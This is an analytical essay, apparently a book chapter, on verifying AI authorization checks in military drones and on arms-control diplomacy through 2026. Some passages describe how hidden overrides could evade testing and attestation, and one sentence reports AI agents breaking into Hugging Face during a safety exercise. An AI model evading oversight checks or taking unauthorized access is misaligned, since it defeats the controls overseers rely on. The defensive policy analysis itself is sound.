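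Suppose the republic thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating. It has a test that catches 60% of cheats but also wrongly flags 5% of honest systems. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 systems like the rival's, 300 would be cheats and 700 honest:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cheats | 180 | 120 |
| 700 honest systems | 35 | 665 |

Of the 785 systems that pass, 120 are cheats, so the chance that a rival is cheating after a pass is still about 15%. A failed test isn't conclusive either, since about one in six flagged systems is honest. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings by first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation before imposing any penalty.

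Repeating the test would help if a cheat had an independent 60% chance of failing each time. A second pass would then lower the chance of cheating to about 7%, and a third to about 3%. But a well-hidden override that survives the test once will probably survive it again. If the same 120 cheats passed every time, the republic would learn nothing more by repeating the test, and a different method would work better. For example, if informants exposed half of those 120 cheats and accused no honest state, the chance that a state was cheating would fall to about 8% if it passed the test and no informant accused it.

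Whether 15% is low enough depends on the game. In the earlier stag hunt, the republic should adopt checks if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to have them. Its initial estimate of a 30% chance of cheating would have led it to adopt them without any test, so a pass would not change its decision. A republic that started at 60% would lower its estimate to about 39% after a pass and adopt checks as a result. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even complete trust in the rival would not justify adopting them.

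### Proof from the chip

Hardware attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of what software it is running. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can then use a secret key inside the chip to sign a statement of which program is running. If inspectors had already read the program, a signed statement from each drone in service would show that it runs the version they read. The inspectors could request new statements after leaving, which would help to show that nobody had removed the authorization check.

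Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program does what the rival claims. It works best when a small program, separate from the AI model, checks only an order's form. Inspectors could read that whole program and confirm that it looks for a valid signature from the legislature. If the model itself judges whether an order is lawful, the chip can confirm only that the drone carries the model the inspectors tested. It cannot resolve the doubts that remained after testing.

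Even a sound program is useless if the drone can fire without running it. Inspectors would also have to examine the drone's wiring and other software to make sure no command can reach the weapon by another route. This is harder than reading one small program, and the rival has good reasons not to allow it.

Attestation also depends on the chip being trustworthy. Its manufacturer normally decides which software it will accept, and the rival might well make the chips in its own drones. Baker and colleagues expect that states could hack current versions of these security features. They want secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, meaning that disabling it leaves traces, but someone then has to inspect randomly chosen chips for them. Harack makes a similar point about confidential computing, a related feature that protects data while a chip processes it. Companies developed it for commercial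 customers, and he thinks it could be foolhardy to rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

For more sensitive secrets, Harack suggests a two-stage design. A state first runs its computations on its own hardware, which also produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that identifies the data without revealing any of it. The state later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The commitment shows whether the state has brought the true data, and an agreed program checks that the computations followed the rules and reports only the result. Nobody had built such a centre when he wrote.

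In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate how far methods like these could go. They think states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for regulating AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for instance that treaties would have to cover even very secret uses of AI. This makes their confidence about data centres more convincing, but their verdict on weapons may be somewhat too gloomy. A treaty on authorization checks would still require much of the verification they consider hardest, because it would govern the detailed behaviour of mobile weapons in secret military use.

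### Inspecting computing sites

Data centres are easier to inspect than drones because they are large and don't move. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of research on verification lists what inspectors would need to know about AI development: where the chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting AI can do. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that would measure, for example, how much power the chips draw, and devices that would intercept data passing between chips. Inspectors could compare the results with what the state had declared. If a data centre had done far more computing than the declared work required, the state would have to explain the difference.

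These methods apply to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They could help establish which large military model a rival had trained and whether it had trained another in secret. They are much less likely to detect a small amount of further training that removes the authorization check. For example, Baker and colleagues write that states could verify a rule about 90% of the data used to train a leading model, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a small computation would be enough to break the stricter rule.

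Inspectors at a data centre can learn little about what happens to a model once it is on a drone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the detection of forbidden uses, such as AI in nuclear systems, to future research. It suggests hardware licences that would detect unauthorized code when the AI runs, but the republic would still need to know whether it can trust the rival's chips.

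### Sealed records of attacks

Since nobody can prove in advance that a weapon will not fire by itself, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person gave the order. The operator's console would record what the operator saw, what the operator's hands did on the controls, the commands that followed, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A device with a public design, called a glass box, would store the time and a hash, which is a short code computed from the record.

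If anyone changed a single bit of the record, its hash would no longer match. Nobody could reconstruct the record from the hash, so a spy who stole the hash would learn nothing useful. A second glass box, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired and store the console's hash, to show that the command came before the shot. International inspectors would collect the hashes regularly. Months later, when the information could no longer affect the fighting, they would ask for the records of certain attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann's example of a suspicious attack is one in which a swarm split into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

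The same scheme could record authorization if the record also included the legislature's signed approval and the time of the vote. Altmann thinks the technical demands are modest, because armies already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks and software for computing hashes is widely used. He offers the scheme partly in response to a US government commission's conclusion that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". But he acknowledges that researchers still have to study systematically how a state might cheat.

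Sealed records would be most useful for a conduct check. Wars involve many attacks, and a state that expects an inquiry into some of them has a reason to keep the check switched on. The records would come too late to help with a war-initiation check, because a state that has suffered a surprise attack gains little from learning a year later that no legislature approved it. The records also cover only weapons that have a glass box, so inspectors would still have to find any weapons the rival had not registered.

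### Intelligence and whistleblowers

People who build or maintain the AI may know about a hidden override that no test would find. Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. Inspectors could also interview staff and check whether their accounts conflict. How well either method works depends on how many people take part in the cheating and how loyal they are. Training a large model takes a large staff, but a few trusted engineers might be able to remove a check from drones that already have one.

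Intelligence agencies can look for cheating without the rival's permission, but may need luck to find it. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Intelligence is also awkward to use in public, because outsiders often cannot check it.

These methods would probably reveal more about a democracy than about a dictatorship. An engineer who exposed a hidden override in a democracy might have a newspaper to publish the story and a court to protect her. In a dictatorship she would have neither, and her family might suffer too. The democracy could therefore have real checks that its rival believed in and still be unable to tell whether the rival's checks were real.

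### What inspectors learn

More intrusive inspections would catch more cheating, but they would also reveal more about the inspected state. If they reveal too much, the other side may prefer to use the information in an attack instead of keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

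In a simplified example with invented numbers, the rival gains 10 compared with keeping an agreement if it cheats successfully, and loses 15 if inspectors catch it. It will keep the agreement if the chance of detection is above 40%. At 60%, cheating would bring it 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = −5 on average. At 30%, it would bring 2.5. Suppose that any inspection with more than a 30% chance of catching the rival would expose so much that the republic would be tempted to attack. The rival will not accept more than 30% and the republic needs more than 40%, so they cannot agree. If a less revealing method raised the rival's limit to 50%, they could agree on a chance of detection between 40% and 50%.

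Imperfect inspections can work if they make cheating not worth the risk. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can always reach a deal if inspections reveal nothing of military value, even when the temptation to cheat is very strong. This helps correct the objection from rivals, in which the possibility of undetected cheating is decisive. But the result comes from a model, and inspections of authorization checks would reveal a great deal of military value.

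An inspector who understood the republic's check would know where the AI looks for the legislature's approval, what it does when it cannot reach the register, and which signs make it treat a mission as domestic. An inspection that proved the check was genuine could therefore also show an enemy how to cause false refusals, like those on the first night of the war in the earlier example.

A ruler who fears his own generals would have even more to lose. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be especially severe at military bases, at facilities that protect a regime from its own population, and in states that keep most of their affairs secret. All three concerns apply to the way a ruler's AI confirms his orders. Anyone who understood that process well enough to verify it might also know how to help a general take over.

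Such fears can prevent agreement even when a state has nothing to hide. Iraq had suspended its unconventional weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. Doubts about whether the programmes had ended persisted and contributed to the 2003 war. If a rival refused to let anyone inspect its authorization checks, the republic would likewise learn little from the refusal, since honest and dishonest rulers would both have reason to refuse.

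Newer methods might make the trade-off less severe. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran an agreed program on private data from more than one organization without revealing the data to each other. Both sides can read such a program beforehand, and it can report no more than a pass or a fail, whereas a human inspector would remember other things he saw. But the participants in the demonstration were cooperating. Two hostile armies would also need proof that the examined software was the software on each other's drones, and somebody would probably have to visit a military base to get it.

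### When permitted and forbidden weapons look alike

Vaynman and Volpe argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and economies use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals many unrelated secrets. Technologies with both problems fall into what they call a "dead zone", where agreements rarely succeed.

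They examined 24 military technologies and put five in the dead zone for at least part of their history, including drones and cyber weapons. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a ban in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to have the American Space Shuttle treated as a weapon. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about other American satellites. The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective verification and which the Soviet Union violated.

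States can agree to limit a technology even when its permitted and forbidden uses look alike, as they have with nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, yet many states let international inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to how narrowly nuclear technology is used, since inspectors who visit an enrichment plant learn little about an army's tanks or aircraft.

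They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because armies and companies will use it for almost everything and its purpose will be hidden in its code. With authorization checks, the resemblance is even closer than in their examples, because inspectors would have to tell apart two military drones of the same model, on the same base, with the same job. The forecast assumes that inspectors must see the AI's inner workings, but methods that report only a pass or a fail may partly remove that need in data centres. For drones, Harack and colleagues' rating of "limited" suggests that the improvement will be small.

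Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour they can observe instead of capabilities they cannot. For instance, the republic and its rival could agree that no armed drone will enter a strip along the border unless its owner's legislature has approved. Radar could detect a violation without anyone reading the software. This would not reveal whether the drones check authorization, and a state could respond only after a violation had begun. But a wide enough strip would give the republic some warning before an attack.

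### Who needs to verify a domestic-use check

The republic does not need to know whether its rival has a domestic-use check. A rival that secretly lacked one would gain very little fighting power, and the republic's own check would still protect its parliament. Difficulty in verifying checks is therefore a serious objection to relying on a rival's war-initiation or conduct check, but hardly an objection to adopting a domestic-use check alone.

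Parliament, the courts and the voters do need to know whether the republic's own check is real. They have to establish the same five claims, but here the president is the one who might cheat. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), note that many methods for verifying international agreements would also work for domestic regulation. Parliament could require by law that its inspectors receive the source code, keep an office at the command centre and take drones from any base without notice. Transparency compromises security much less at home, because parliament, unlike a rival state, would not use what it learns to attack the army. Its inspectors might still leak secrets or work for a foreign power, so they would need security clearances from someone other than the president.

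With such access, parliament's inspectors could check a random sample of drones. Suppose the republic has 10,000 drones and the president has had the check removed from 500. If the inspectors choose 60 at random and can recognize a missing check, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone. If only 50 drones lack the check, the chance falls to about 26%, and 50 armed drones might be enough to occupy a parliament. The inspectors should therefore examine every drone stationed near the capital and sample the others. Sampling would not reveal an override hidden in all 10,000, so parliament would also need the source code and legal protection for engineers who report what they know.

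Foreign inspectors would add little to this protection, and they could make the check more dangerous by learning how to trigger false refusals. The republic could show its rival the law, and even an exercise, but let only its own inspectors examine the software. A war-initiation check is different, because part of its value comes from making a rival less afraid. That reassurance would depend on how much of the check the republic chose to reveal and how much of it the rival believed.

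## Agreements on mutual restraint

An agreement matters when a check would weaken a state's forces in battle so much that each state would adopt it only if the other did too. This is most likely for a war-initiation check on an army's main strike force, or for a conduct check. A state does not need an agreement for a check that is worth having whatever its rival does. This is often true of a domestic-use check, because it protects a parliament while weakening forces in battle very little.

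In the stag hunt, each state would keep an agreement on mutual restraint as long as it expected the other to keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise alone would not stop it from cheating. But rivals face each other again every year, and a state that cheats now may suffer for it later.

### How repetition can sustain restraint

Suppose that two states play a prisoner's dilemma every year, with the following invented payoffs. A state that cheats, by fielding obedient AI while its rival keeps its authorization checks, gets 5 that year. Each state gets 3 if both keep their checks and 1 if both field obedient AI. A state whose rival cheats gets less than 1, but the exact figure does not affect the calculation.

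Both states follow the same rule. They keep their checks until they discover that the other has cheated, and then they field obedient AI for good. Let δ be the value that a state places today on a payoff of 1 that arrives next year. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If the rival discovers the cheating within a year, the cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later year:

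5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

If the cheating goes unseen for four years, the cheating state gets 5 in each of those years and 1 in each year afterwards, which is worth 5(1 − δ⁴)/(1 − δ) + δ⁴/(1 − δ). The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ⁴, so δ⁴ must be at least 0.5 and δ at least 0.84.

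In both cases, a payoff in the year when retaliation begins has to be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. A government with a δ of 0.9 would keep the agreement even if discovery took six years. One with a δ of 0.8 would keep it only if discovery took three years or less, and a hidden override might well stay secret for longer. Leaders may care little about later years because they don't expect to still be in office. A leader who sees a 20% chance of losing power each year, and cares about nothing after that, has a δ of at most 0.8.

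States can also reduce the gain from cheating. If a state that cheated alone got 3.5 instead of 5, a four-year delay would require a δ of only about 0.67. A state gains less by leaving out a check that takes away little fighting power, so an agreement on such checks is easier to sustain.

Under permanent retaliation, a single mistaken accusation can end the agreement. If there is a 5% chance each year that one state wrongly accuses the other, there is a 40% chance that the agreement will collapse within ten years even though both have kept it. The states could instead suspend their checks for two years after a violation and then return to them. A state caught cheating within a year would gain 2 in the year of the violation and lose 2 in each of the next two, so restraint requires δ + δ² ≥ 1, or a δ of at least 0.62. This agreement would survive mistakes better, but it would require more patient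 governments than permanent retaliation does.

The threat of returning to obedient AI can't sustain an agreement if cheating lets a state win so completely that its victim can't retaliate. It also fails if one ruler prefers that both states use obedient AI. The autocrat in the earlier game valued checks at −3 because they limited his power at home. He would welcome a return to obedient AI, so the threat of it would not deter him, and an agreement with such a ruler has to include something he wants.

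### What each term asks of a ruler

An elected president and an autocrat both want to stop a rebellious officer, a hacker or a faulty machine from starting a war, but they are much less likely to agree that anyone should be able to stop the ruler from starting one.

| Possible term | Does it prevent unauthorized use by subordinates? | Does it limit the ruler? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel declarations, in which each government announces its own policy | Only if the policy does | Only if the policy does |
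| Human approval for nuclear use | Partly, because a machine cannot launch alone but a rogue officer might | No, since he can be the human |
| War-initiation checks on named weapons | Yes | Yes, if the body that approves is independent of him |
| Shared technology for authorizing orders | Yes | No |
| A hotline for incidents | No, but it may limit the damage | No |

Parallel declarations are the easiest to arrange, because nobody has to negotiate a common text. They are weak evidence even in a stag hunt, where both states want the same outcome. In the earlier stag hunt table, a state with obedient AI received a payoff of 1 if its rival had checks and 0 otherwise. A state that meant to field obedient AI would therefore also want its rival to adopt checks, and would make the same declaration as an honest one.

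A war-initiation check on named weapons would do the most to prevent a surprise attack. It could cover long-range strike drones, for instance, but not air defences. However, an autocrat might comply on paper by having a legislature he controls approve whatever he wants. Russia's upper house must approve the use of Russian forces abroad. It did so unanimously on February 22, 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so AI that checked for that vote would have allowed the drones to launch.

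Even an obedient legislature's vote can be useful to a rival if it gives some warning. An agreement could require a public vote and then a wait of several days before the weapons it covers could be used in a first strike. The rival would not have to judge whether the legislature was independent, and the ruler would give up surprise but keep control of the state. He might accept this in return for the same warning from the other side, unless he was planning a surprise attack.

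Sharing authorization technology comes closest to serving both rulers' interests. Each state is safer if nobody can steal the other's drones, and the two can share methods for protecting signatures or confirming senders without revealing where they keep their forces. They would have to exchange published designs rather than finished devices, since neither would trust one made by its enemy. After 2001, American officials considered giving Pakistan authorization locks for its nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officials reportedly feared that the locks would contain a secret switch.

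A democracy would also be helping an autocrat build forces that obey him alone. Such forces would protect him from his generals but put his population at greater risk from him. A democracy might still accept this for nuclear weapons, where unauthorized use could kill millions of people in other countries. It has much less reason to accept it for the small armed drones that an autocrat might send against protesters.

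### Declarations on nuclear weapons and military AI

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and did not provide for inspections. It also did not address authorization, since it did not specify which human decides or whether anyone else must agree. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's approval. The statement suited both leaders because each wanted to make that decision himself rather than leave it to a machine.

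A later summit did not extend this commitment to Russia. Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has more to do with authorization. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It calls for armed forces to use AI within a responsible human chain of command, which implies that only some people are entitled to give orders. But each state defines its own chain of command, and the declaration does not call for AI that checks orders against it. The first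 version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that passage before other states endorsed the final text.

A series of summits on military AI began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement there supporting military AI that respects international law and does not undermine stability or accountability. According to Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat*, the statement was not binding and did not cover AI-guided drones or the risk of escalation. The organizers had not invited Russia, and Israel attended but did not sign.

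The only text in the series that both the United States and China accepted was the vaguest one. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final principles, and the United States and China both declined. Those principles encouraged clear chains of command, so like the Political Declaration they touched on authorization without requiring AI to verify it.

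### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the 2021 review conference, states could agree only to continue their discussions. The opponents of binding rules included the United States, Russia, Japan, India, Australia, South Korea and Israel, according to The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021). China was willing to consider binding rules once states had agreed on definitions.

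An expert group then spent three years on a draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a version of that draft, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to the women's peace organization WILPF, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 in one week in March 2026. The group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4.

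In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to address autonomous weapons. The next review conference opened in Geneva in mid-November and ended early on November 21 without a mandate for a binding treaty. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The expert group will recommend whether the accord should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

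About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because the parties had at least agreed to produce an instrument, and she said a binding one was still possible. This is some progress since 2021, when the group's new mandate had no concrete goal, but the states that lead in autonomous weapons have not promised to accept any limit on them.

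The Geneva talks concern human control and accountability, not authorization. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains the worry that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. A remotely operated drone doesn't raise this problem, even if its operator is a mutineer. The convention also does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances short of armed conflict, so a treaty based on it might not cover drones that a defeated president stations over his parliament.

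The next two years of talks could still produce an instrument that requires states to record who ordered each attack. Investigators could later examine whether that person had the authority to order it. This requirement would help to enforce a conduct check, but it would not stop an unauthorized attack.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made faster progress in private talks, though they published few details. Their officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI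 dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round.

It is unclear whether this round took place as a separate meeting. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19, so the governments may count that as the promised exchange. But neither Bessent nor Trump mentioned a session of the dialogue when they described the trip the next day.

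AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither country should start a major military operation "without a human being involved". This result goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement because it covers conventional war. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

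Xi's own remarks were more general. He wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military commitment would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

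Bessent's formula covers only human control. The "human being involved" could be a president acting without his legislature, or a colonel acting without his president. The formula also doesn't define "major", so a state could let AI start many small operations and deny that any was major. Under the agreement, each leader gives up almost nothing he wants, which probably explains why they could reach it less than two months after agreeing to hold a regular dialogue.

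The incident channel deals instead with actions that neither government ordered. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first need to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

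A call through the channel could prevent a mistaken retaliation, which matters a great deal if retaliation would end an agreement. But a government that had ordered a cyberattack could falsely blame a runaway agent, and a government that had lost control of one might not be believed. Logs of who authorized an operation would help support an honest explanation, although a state would hesitate to show them to a rival. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

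The Chinese and US militaries already hold similar talks about ships and aircraft. They met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to review how well each had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). Like a ban on armed drones in a border strip, those rules cover behaviour that both sides can observe, and they don't require either to explain how its commanders receive orders.

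### The sceptics' case

Several years of declarations and talks produced no agreement requiring a machine to check who was entitled to give an order. Sceptics can argue that this was predictable given states' incentives. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Trump said after his trip, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term, "super intelligence". If the race ends with one winner, there is no later round in which to punish a state for cheating, so the argument that repeated dealings sustain restraint fails.

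This objection is strong against an agreement that would stop states from developing more powerful AI, but weaker against one on authorization checks, because a state can keep improving its AI while requiring a vote before a first strike. Katzke and Futerman's argument that the race endangers even its winner also gives both governments a reason for restraint. Neither reply helps if a leader is convinced he can win quickly and safely.

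An agreement can be useful even if it only protects an autocrat from his own officers, though less so because he would adopt the same controls without it. States can still gain from sharing methods, learning whom to call after an accident and agreeing on what counts as one. If a rival's controls are known to be good, its ruler will also find it harder to blame an attack on a rogue commander. That should make him more careful about ordering one, though it could make a real accident more dangerous because other states may take it for a deliberate attack.

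Sceptics also expect the democracy to keep its word while the autocracy cheats, since violations are harder to hide in a democracy. The democracy can reduce this risk by limiting the agreement to a few weapons and making its own compliance conditional on the rival's. Because authorization checks are software, a rival can remove them easily, but the democracy can also remove its own within days of discovering the deception, rather than spending years building new missiles.

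That speed is dangerous at home, because a president could invent a foreign violation as an excuse to remove the checks that protect the legislature. The agreement should therefore allow only the war-initiation check on the named weapons to lapse, and only with the legislature's consent. There is no reason for the domestic-use check to depend on what the rival does.

### Agreement among allies first

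According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. A democracy could begin with its allies instead. Allies have courts and legislatures that an AI can consult when it checks authorization, and they risk less than rivals would by letting each other inspect their software. They also need a common way to recognize orders when their forces fight under a joint headquarters. In the earlier invented example, a state spent 200 million a year on building and testing its check. Five allies sharing that work equally would each pay 40 million a year, plus the cost of adapting the check to their own laws.

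Allies could also refuse to sell armed drones without a domestic-use check, which would spread the check to countries that can't build their own drones. The states that endorsed the Political Declaration would be an obvious group to start with, since they have already accepted the idea of a responsible chain of command.

However, if every ally adopts a check that makes its forces much less effective in battle, the whole alliance fights worse against a rival that has no such check. The landmine ban shows how much this can matter. After consensus talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only limited restrictions on mines, a group of states negotiated a complete ban outside that convention in 1997. More than 160 countries eventually joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia,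 decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

An allied agreement on war-initiation checks could come under the same pressure, and members exposed to attack might need an exemption for weapons that defend their own territory. An agreement on domestic-use checks should last longer, because Finland would be no safer from Russia if its own drones could attack the Finnish parliament.
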